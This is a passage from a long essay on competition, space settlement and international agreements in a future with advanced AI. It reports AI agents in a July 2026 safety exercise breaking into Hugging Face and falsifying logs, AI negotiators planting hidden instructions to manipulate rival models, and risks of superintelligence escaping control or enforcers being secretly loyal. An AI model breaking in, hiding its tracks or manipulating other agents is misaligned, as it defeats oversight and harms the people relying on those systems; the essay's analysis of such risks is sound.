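The Eudaimonians must also keep their values unchanged throughout the journey. Shulman argued that digital settlers could do this far better than animals, by comparing stored copies and correcting errors. Hanson commented that the strategy requires great foresight and self-control, and that patient settlers need to control a large part of the frontier at the start. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

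The other main assumption is that settled galaxies are easy to defend. If the Locusts could later conquer them, the Eudaimonians might have to keep spending on weapons and never start building good lives. Shulman accepted that the need for defence could disrupt very long-term plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe, but he thought settlers could at least use their resources quickly. By the estimate Sandberg cites, that would achieve only a tiny fraction of what waiting could.

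Locusts may also start with fewer resources. Shulman pointed out that sending the first probes would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would be enthusiastic about creating mere replicators. A project that promised scientific knowledge, protection or happy lives would attract more support. A smaller starting share matters a great deal if starting shares largely decide final shares, and less if a small group of locusts can keep growing faster than everyone else.

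### What selection might remove

Shulman's settlers can hold their values fixed while they compete. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom considered what might happen if competitors could not. He warned that unguided evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Population growth could lower living standards until life was barely worth living. Beings without consciousness might also outcompete conscious ones.

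This could happen quickly among digital minds, since they might be easy to copy and redesign. Suppose a version that never rests earns enough to make 2 per cent more copies of itself per generation than an otherwise identical version that enjoys its leisure. If they start in equal numbers, the first version outnumbers the second by about seven to one after 100 generations, so leisure can disappear even if nobody dislikes it.

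In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, because the parties chose them, and competition that people set up deliberately, such as elections.

The main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or were forced to take up farming. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Assadi argues that most people would probably not have chosen this change but had no way to coordinate against it worldwide.

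Modern societies often keep practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage, but Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. First, people today are rich enough to spend on things that do not help them survive, but that surplus could disappear if wealth eventually stops growing and population does not. Second, technology changes too quickly for any one set of institutions to prove fittest and spread everywhere. If technological progress stops, the same practices could stay advantageous indefinitely, and selection would have time to favour them.

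AI systems that kept their goals unchanged could also hold a whole civilisation to aims people had chosen once, as in MacAskill's example of a constitution. Selection can therefore be much weaker among digital minds than among animals, but only if their makers want stable values and have the means to preserve them.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Several powers could agree to ban them together. Or defence could be so strong that each power could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

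P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where the second and third probabilities each assume that the earlier conditions have failed.

Someone who puts these probabilities at 60, 50 and 40 per cent must accept at least a 12 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get the minimum below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, each condition would need about a 78 per cent chance of holding if the others had failed. The formula makes the danger hard to dismiss but does not show that it is likely. It also leaves out the possibility that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. Someone who doubts that competition always leads to an evolutionary future when all three conditions fail can reject the minimum altogether.

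Strong defence has protected an uncompetitive way of life before. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean did not have to compete with farmers who could not reach them, and some still live much as their ancestors did. But the protection came from distance, and it weakened when outsiders acquired better ships. A power that relies on the distance between galaxies needs to be confident that nobody will invent a comparable improvement in travel.

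### Whether a locust world would be worthless

A world shaped by extreme competition might still contain much that people value. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit intelligent rivals. They would keep learning and becoming more intelligent. If every mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thinking is conscious, a locust world could hold an enormous amount of consciousness.

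A universe shaped by this competition might also be varied. A universe full of identical paper clips seems bleak partly because it is repetitive, but competitors who keep adapting to one another could resemble an ecosystem, with many ways of life and constant change. Some would gain by cooperating. If pleasure comes from getting what one wants, successful locusts might even feel it.

Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously but gives reasons not to rely on them. When competition strongly rewards one thing and people value another, the two may stop occurring together, even if they were closely connected before. Cooperation is useful between equals, for example, but the strong have little reason to help those who have nothing to offer. Missiles and factories are often not beautiful, even though elegant machines can be. Consciousness may be an unnecessary feature that uses resources and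 that evolution happened to give animals.

Consciousness does not by itself make a world good. If fear makes workers more productive than joy, competition will favour frightened workers. Carlsmith compares a locust future to nature today, in which some people see mostly beauty and others mostly suffering. He also considers whether such a world might contain good things that nobody has yet imagined. It might, but if those things are very specific, there is little reason to expect competition to produce them by accident.

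Competition between sellers serves good values only as long as people who hold those values remain rich enough to buy. Some people have more confidence in markets because companies compete by offering what customers want. Carlsmith replies that a market responds to wants in proportion to the money behind them. If unconscious machines that want staples and paper clips owned most of the wealth, they could trade efficiently while producing nothing anyone else valued.

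It is unclear how bad a locust world would be, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to say which minds have it. For someone with linear values, even a pleasant ecosystem could fall far short of the best use of the same resources. Someone with diminishing values might be satisfied with it if it contained little suffering and left some safe places for other ways of life.

### Control early enough to matter

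If locusts will not agree to restrain themselves, others have to stop them from arising or becoming strong. Carlsmith lists bans on creating beings with locust values, and limits on space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, technology and weapons. Like an agreement to slow settlement, such measures would have to cover nearly every power and begin before the fastest settlers left.

Carlsmith finds this prospect frightening and compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children to stop them from overthrowing him. A ruler could use the same powers against any fast-growing group, whatever its values. People who supported control expecting it to be wise and limited might instead get a tyranny, or an incompetent monopoly that ended learning and experiment.

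One member of his audience suggested allowing every kind of value except those of the locusts. This would need much less control if locust values are the only serious problem. But there may be no sharp line between valuing growth a little too much and valuing nothing else, and an official who drew that line could classify political rivals as locusts. A narrow ban would also not help a power that was at a disadvantage because it was honest or cautious. Its rivals might want ordinary things and be willing to do more to get them.

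Even a world government could fail. Assadi notes that if one lasted a million years and then split into competing states, it would have ruled for only a small part of the time left to life on Earth. While it lasted, it would have to limit competition among its own colonies, companies and AI systems. Bostrom proposes that a singleton should change which traits succeed within its borders. For example, it could tax pure expansion and use the money to support conscious beings who would otherwise be outcompeted. But a government strong enough to do this for millions of years would have no neighbours to correct it if it went wrong, and Assadi warns that a world tyranny could make itself more stable by forbidding change.

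A policy of restraint that worked within one civilisation could still fail if that civilisation met aliens who had not restrained themselves. Carlsmith thinks such a meeting is unlikely because he suspects life is extremely rare.

How much control is worth risking depends on how much value free competition would destroy. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. If that is right, and if failed control would leave a tyranny with no value, an attempt at perfect control would need a more than 80 per cent chance of success to be worth making. If competition would instead destroy 90 per cent of the value, a chance just above 10 per cent would be enough.

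Carlsmith gives no such figures. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust values are concerned, despite the risks. If powers wait for better evidence about speed and defence in space, the first locust settlers may already have left. But if they act without it, they may set up a permanent tyranny to prevent a danger that strong defence would have contained.

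## Agreements that could keep several powers and limit the damage

Many agreements fall between unrestricted rivalry and a government strong enough to stop every locust. They range from those in which powers promise only to warn each other of accidents to those that give a world government the final decision. Agreements that need little authority are easier to reach and do less damage if they go wrong, but they also prevent fewer harms.

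### Rules of conduct and incident channels

The least demanding agreements set rules for how armed forces behave near each other and whom they call when something goes wrong. They reduce the risk of war by mistake but do nothing about deliberate races or threats.

The United States and China signed such an agreement for ships and aircraft in 1998, but the meetings under it stopped during a crisis, when the two sides most needed them. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that they stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024.

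The two countries are now trying to build a similar channel for AI. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced another round and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

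A July 2026 incident shows why a channel might help. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If such agents broke into Chinese hospitals, Beijing might think the United States had attacked. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

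A warning is also hard to check. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side has reason to doubt what it hears. An honest warning may reveal secrets about the sender's AI systems, which gives the sender a reason to report late.

Later announcements added aims but few details. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

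Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi wanted both countries to keep AI under human control. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November.

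A rule that a human must be involved is hard to enforce, because an officer can satisfy it by approving an AI's recommendation within two seconds, and foreign inspectors cannot watch command rooms. The talks have not slowed the wider competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations now allow.

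### Limits on arms and AI development

Limits on AI development address the race itself, the neglect of safety, and the fear of falling behind, which can lead to preventive war. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft treaty with two thresholds for the computing power that goes into an AI system. States would regulate systems above the "danger threshold" and would not build any above the "moratorium threshold".

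The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, has drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that AI development may reach a point after which people can no longer correct their mistakes. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement's members as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

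Computing power is convenient to limit because large training runs need many specialised chips, which few factories can make. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. The owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check whether those records account for the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

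Suppose inspectors examine one in every 200 chips each month, chosen at random. If a state uses 1,000 chips for a forbidden run that month, the inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of examining at least one of those chips. If it uses 100, the chance is 39 per cent. Inspection therefore works better for large runs than for small ones, and it fails if the state has unregistered chips.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, then after five years a state can do 32 times as much under the same limit. To prevent this, members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe. Forethought suggests limiting things that are easier to see, such as how many chips or power stations each country builds per year.

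Powers can also abuse limits. A leading power may propose a freeze to stay ahead, or use inspections to steal secrets. A coalition that enforces limits by force could use a data centre of unclear purpose as an excuse for war. Members would be less likely to do so if they agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence and began with small penalties, but a violator close to a decisive advantage might not leave enough time for small penalties to work.

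### What space law leaves open

The main law on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", so a state cannot lawfully annex Mars, even if its citizens settle there first.

But the article does not say who owns extracted material. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids, while denying that this amounts to a claim of sovereignty. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States promotes, also say that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. On this reading, a company could take apart an asteroid it does not own and keep all the material, and a power with the necessary machines could do the same to a whole planet.

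Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government cannot escape the treaty by acting through a company. But no court automatically hears disputes under the treaty, and any member can leave with a year's notice. The 1979 Moon Agreement called for an international system to govern the use of resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

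Forethought expects the real rule to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes resources first holds them indefinitely. It also thinks governments may start to take large-scale settlement seriously only a few years before it begins, so it proposes adding small clauses to new laws now. One clause would require international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system, or would allow travel there only for scientific purposes. Few people have reason to oppose this today, since nobody can yet make the journey.

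### Dividing space, auctioning it or waiting

Powers could agree on shares of space before anyone leaves Earth. If they all trusted the agreement, none would need to race. Choosing the shares would be difficult. Equal shares for each state would favour small countries, and shares based on population would raise the question of whether digital minds and future people count. Powers would also have to decide whether owners may do anything they like with their galaxies, including creating beings that suffer.

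An auction lets buyers choose what they want, so a power that cares only about nearby stars doesn't have to bid on distant galaxies. There is some precedent for auctioning something nobody used to own. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), people treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million.

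Auctions favour those who are already rich. Suppose three powers hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the world's wealth, all have linear values, and each bids everything it has. They get space in the same proportions. If an authority instead gives them equal credits that they can spend only in the auction, each can buy a third. Equal credits give the powers an equal start and still let each choose what to bid for, but the powers must still agree that equality between them is fair.

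Giving individuals tradeable shares does not guarantee a lasting division. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for tiny sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who were given stars might also sell them for very little if they needed money for rent.

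The third option is to delay settlement until people know more. On Sandberg's figures, a thousand-year delay would forfeit only about one part in five million of the reachable universe. A ban could take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, as Forethought suggests. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a partial precedent, because it froze territorial claims and allowed for a review after 30 years.

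Launches from Earth are easy to see, so inspectors could probably detect a violation early on. They would find it much harder once many factories operated throughout the solar system. A probe that has left at close to the speed of light may be impossible to catch, so enforcement has to happen before launch.

A delay can still end in an unfair division. If one power becomes much stronger on Earth in the meantime, it can demand nearly everything when the ban ends. The powers would be safer if they agreed on minimum shares at the start and postponed decisions about how to use them.

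### How AI could make promises binding

A promise about shares of the cosmos means little if the strongest power can later ignore it. Forethought considers how powers might keep such promises without a higher authority to enforce them. One method is for the powers to grow in step, keeping their strengths roughly in the agreed proportion. They watch each other and respond to any small violation before it becomes a large one.

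Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 10 a year to a power. If it cheats, it gets 30 in the first year and 5 in every later year, because its rival retaliates. Cheating therefore gains it 20 once and loses it 5 in every later year. The power will keep the agreement if it values a gain next year at least 80 per cent as much as the same gain this year. But if cheating brings a decisive advantage, the rival cannot retaliate, and the agreement fails however patient the power is.

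The powers must therefore prevent any single violation from being decisive, which may require limiting defences as well as weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. Under a similar agreement on AI, each power might leave the others some way to disable its AI systems.

AI could also carry out parts of a contract. Each power could authorize an AI system to respond to violations in proportion to their severity, and even to damage that power's own assets if the power broke its word. For ordinary contracts, an AI arbiter could hold a deposit and hand it over when agreed conditions were met. Powers cannot deposit galaxies they do not yet have, so for the largest promises they would need a system strong enough to enforce them later.

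Verification is the weak point in all these arrangements. Each power has to know that its rival's system will do what its designers claim, and that no other system can override it. AI might also help with this. Two powers could jointly examine an AI inspector, run it on a sealed computer inside a secret facility, and let it report only whether the facility complied, so that it wouldn't reveal the facility's secrets. Both sides would still have to trust the chips, the software and the seal.

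The powers could also jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement, like the treaty enforcer that MacAskill imagines. In the past, an enforcer strong enough to be useful would also have been extremely valuable to capture. Forethought suggests that an AI enforcer could be harder to corrupt because the powers would design its motives together and could inspect them. That depends on large advances in interpretability, and each power would have a strong incentive to make the system secretly loyal to itself.

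A joint system could manage shared resources for both powers' aims as well as enforce agreements, but its designers would have to state its goal carefully. Suppose two powers with linear values want 100 galaxies for incompatible purposes. A system told to maximise 60 per cent of the first power's value plus 40 per cent of the second's would give all 100 to the first power, because each galaxy adds more to the total there. If it instead maximised the product of the two powers' values, it would give each of them 50. The powers could also set a minimum share for each and let the system look for hybrid goods and trades when allocating the rest.

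Finally, powers can make themselves dependent on one another. European states merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Powers might do the same with AI by putting chip production in one country and power supply in another. Forethought is more hopeful than not that a mix of these methods could work, but it is fairly unsure. It also warns that leaders may reject the most promising methods because they seem strange and untested.

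### Bargaining experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can bargain and share resources. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held well over 100,000 bargaining sessions. Warm negotiators did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share. Some used tricks unique to AI, such as inserting hidden instructions to manipulate the other side's model.

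Repeated games are closer to the idea of growing in step. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside simple strategies such as copying the opponent's last move. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round and collected nearly 32,000 written explanations from the models. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's were the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal.

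In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had five copies of a language model fish from a shared lake over 12 simulated months. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Each copy can therefore take 10 tonnes a month without reducing the stock. Most models overfished until the lake collapsed, and even the best model avoided this in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

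Greater reasoning ability did not reliably improve cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, gave models a repeated game in which they could contribute to a common fund and pay to reward or punish others. Some ordinary language models kept their contributions high, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often failed to cooperate.

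All these models are now old, and the experiments provide very little evidence about how states would behave. The agents had nothing real to lose, no citizens or armies, and no way to inspect each other's code. Copies of one model may also cooperate because they think alike, which rival governments cannot count on. The most useful finding is that cooperation varied greatly with the model and its instructions, so a power that hands negotiations to an AI should test it in the kind of bargain it will face, including against opponents that try to manipulate it.

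### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

Forethought points out that some good deals disappear if humanity postpones permanent decisions, as many people think it should, until it has had time to reflect with the help of advanced AI. House insurance works because neither side knows whether the house will burn down, and nobody will sell insurance after the fire. In the same way, two powers may agree to share the future while either could win the race, but the winner has little reason to share afterwards.

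Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so an extra unit matters less the more it already has. The gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 10,000. A deal that gives each 5,000 units is far better for both.

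In general, a power with a chance *p* of winning will accept any share above 10^(4*p*) units. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power receives the least it would accept.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

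An equal split suits both powers until one of them has about a 92 per cent chance of winning. After that, a deal is still possible, but it has to favour the leader.

Waiting reduces the surplus on average. Suppose the two powers have even odds of winning today, but by next year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance, and each is equally likely to be the one that pulls ahead. The surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever power it is. Forethought shows that the expected surplus also falls if one power already leads. The leader may want to hold out for better terms in that case, but the weaker power can offer it enough of today's larger surplus to make an early deal worthwhile for both.

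The example assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95 per cent chance, each demands 6,310 units and no deal is possible. At 90 per cent each, their demands add up to less than 8,000, so a deal is still possible even when both sides are quite overconfident.

It depends more heavily on diminishing values. Two powers with linear values and even chances of winning would each demand about 5,000 units, leaving no surplus. They would gain from a deal only by avoiding losses from racing or fighting, or through moral trade. The powers that most want the distant galaxies are therefore the hardest to bargain with in this way.

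Powers can also make deals that depend on which moral view turns out to be correct. Suppose Ava and Ben have 50 units of resources each. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that resources will do 100 times as much moral good as usual, while Ben values them equally in both cases. Ben can promise Ava all his units if the high-stakes case comes true, and she can promise him 6 of hers if it does not. His expected holdings rise slightly, from 50 to 50.4, while the good she expects to do nearly doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. When two powers are equally rich, such a deal can at most double the good Ava expects to do, because she cannot gain more than Ben has.

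The strongest objection to early deals is that people may not understand what they are giving away. A government might sell its claim to other galaxies because it sees no use for them, then find a century later that nearly everything it values depends on them. This is different from losing a fair bet. Buying insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down, but it may be one if the buyer did not understand the policy.

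Forethought suggests several safeguards. A rule could limit each party to committing, say, 10 per cent of its future resources, so that a bad deal could not ruin it. The parties could agree that a later, wiser AI may cancel the deal if it judges that one side seriously misunderstood the terms. They could settle only who owns resources and leave open how to use them.

A deal could also expire, much as the Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. But this brings back the original problem, since the stronger power can demand more when the deal ends, and both may race to be stronger by then. Cancellation clauses have a similar weakness if the power that benefits from cancelling can influence the judge. Rival powers therefore seem better off making the minimum shares permanent and everything else temporary.

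### A convention on the intelligence explosion

Most governments will not negotiate about galaxies while settling them seems centuries away. In a proposal that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill looks for a moment when governments would take the issue seriously but still have time to act. He focuses on the intelligence explosion, a period of months or years in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including in AI itself.

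Under his plan, experts would define the start of this period in advance, using AI tests, investment and economic growth as guides. A panel would decide when the world had reached that point. The United States would commit beforehand to pausing development of its most advanced AI for one month and holding an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal AI models or take other aggressive action.

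The convention would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds and the protection of democracy. AI systems could help the delegates, who would also know much more about the technology than people do now. MacAskill thinks a month is short enough for the United States to keep its lead, and that pausing would reduce the risk of theft or attack by frightened rivals. Delegates could extend the month if it proved too short.

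MacAskill expects the United States would still make most decisions, because it would probably not accept the plan otherwise. He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States largely wrote. Other powers might conclude that the convention only gave formal approval to American dominance. The United States could also soon ignore the treaties if its lead kept growing, unless the convention created a way to enforce them, such as joint control of later AI development.

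The plan suits an intelligence explosion that takes months or a few years. If AI improved within days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it improved over decades, ordinary diplomacy could be enough. The panel might also declare the start too early or wait for an explosion that never came. One reader pointed out that governments which doubt the idea might promise large concessions because they expect never to have to honour them. By Forethought's reasoning about uncertainty, such doubts could make governments more willing to sign an agreement but less likely to keep it.

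Holding the convention later would give the powers better information, but by then one of them might be close to winning. In Forethought's example, the United States would still accept an equal split if it had a 90 per cent chance of victory, but not if it had a 95 per cent chance. The powers could reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum shares now and leaving the detailed treaties to the convention.

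### A joint AI project

Governments could avoid racing each other by building advanced AI together. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill argues that such a project should first of all be politically feasible. It should also have at least a short monopoly on human-level AI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable.

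One model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States led it, but other countries shared in its ownership and benefits. Its founders began with an interim agreement and opened talks on a permanent one after five years, which helped persuade other countries to join. Forethought uses Intelsat as an example of how countries could treat AI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

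Members would need a rule for voting. If votes depended on population, a country could gain control by creating digital citizens. A country that started with 100 million of them and doubled their number every month would have more than the Earth's present population within seven months. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. Forethought therefore favours fixed votes that give larger countries more weight, though it admits that these weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

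It also favours a coalition of democracies over a project that includes every country. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a joint project. Survey answers are weak evidence of how governments would use superintelligence, and a coalition without China would leave the most important rivalry in place.

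Members would have to share the project's benefits and promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that outsiders would not attack the project or steal its models. Forethought suggests that China might even agree to let the United States lead alone if it could rely on such promises. The United States would have good reason to offer them, since most governments would much prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of the future's wealth to an 80 per cent chance of all of it. But China would have to accept a period in which it could not enforce the promises itself.

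A joint project might also turn into a world government. Its members could reduce the danger by dividing control of the computers, requiring several governments to approve major changes to the AI, and giving each government its own copy of the finished system. But each safeguard would make it easier for members to block decisions, or to leave and start racing again.

### One power instead of several

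A world government could deal with every harm that the weaker agreements leave. It could stop races by licensing AI projects and launches, punish extortion, divide space by law, prevent locust values from taking over, and tax people to pay for shared goods. Its solutions wouldn't need every rival's agreement, and no rival could gain by leaving.

It would also make everything depend on one set of rulers, with none of the neighbours that Bostrom expects to correct a bad government. Forethought warns that even a democracy might become a dictatorship once it no longer needed people to work or fight.

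Suppose that any ruler, whether of one power or the whole world, has an even chance of using resources well, and that several competing powers would waste 20 per cent of all resources on their rivalry. About half of what remains would go to good rulers, so the several powers would together achieve about 40 per cent of the possible good on linear values. A world government would waste nothing and achieve either everything or nothing, for an average of 50 per cent. Moral trade and learning would have to improve the several powers' result by a quarter to match that average.

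On the square-root values used earlier, the several powers achieve about 63 per cent, while the world government still averages 50 per cent. The world government would do better only if rivalry wasted more than half of all resources.

The chance of good rulers also depends on how the world government comes to power. If democracies created it by treaty, with working courts and elections, that chance might be much better than even. If the chance were above 63 per cent, the government would do better than the several powers on both kinds of values in this example. If the government came from conquest, the chance could be much worse. The case for a world government is therefore weakest during a race that one side is about to win, although that is when people might most want to create one quickly.

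A narrower authority could provide some of the benefits by controlling only weapons of mass destruction, threats and launches beyond the solar system, and leaving everything else to its members. Its members could still experiment, compete for residents and trade. But an authority strong enough to stop any power from launching a probe could probably seize other functions too. To guard against this, the members could build the authority's AI systems to refuse orders outside its mandate, and could make the mandate expire every 20 years unless every member renews it. The expiry would protect them only if they could still shut the authority down, and members able to do that could also escape its rules.
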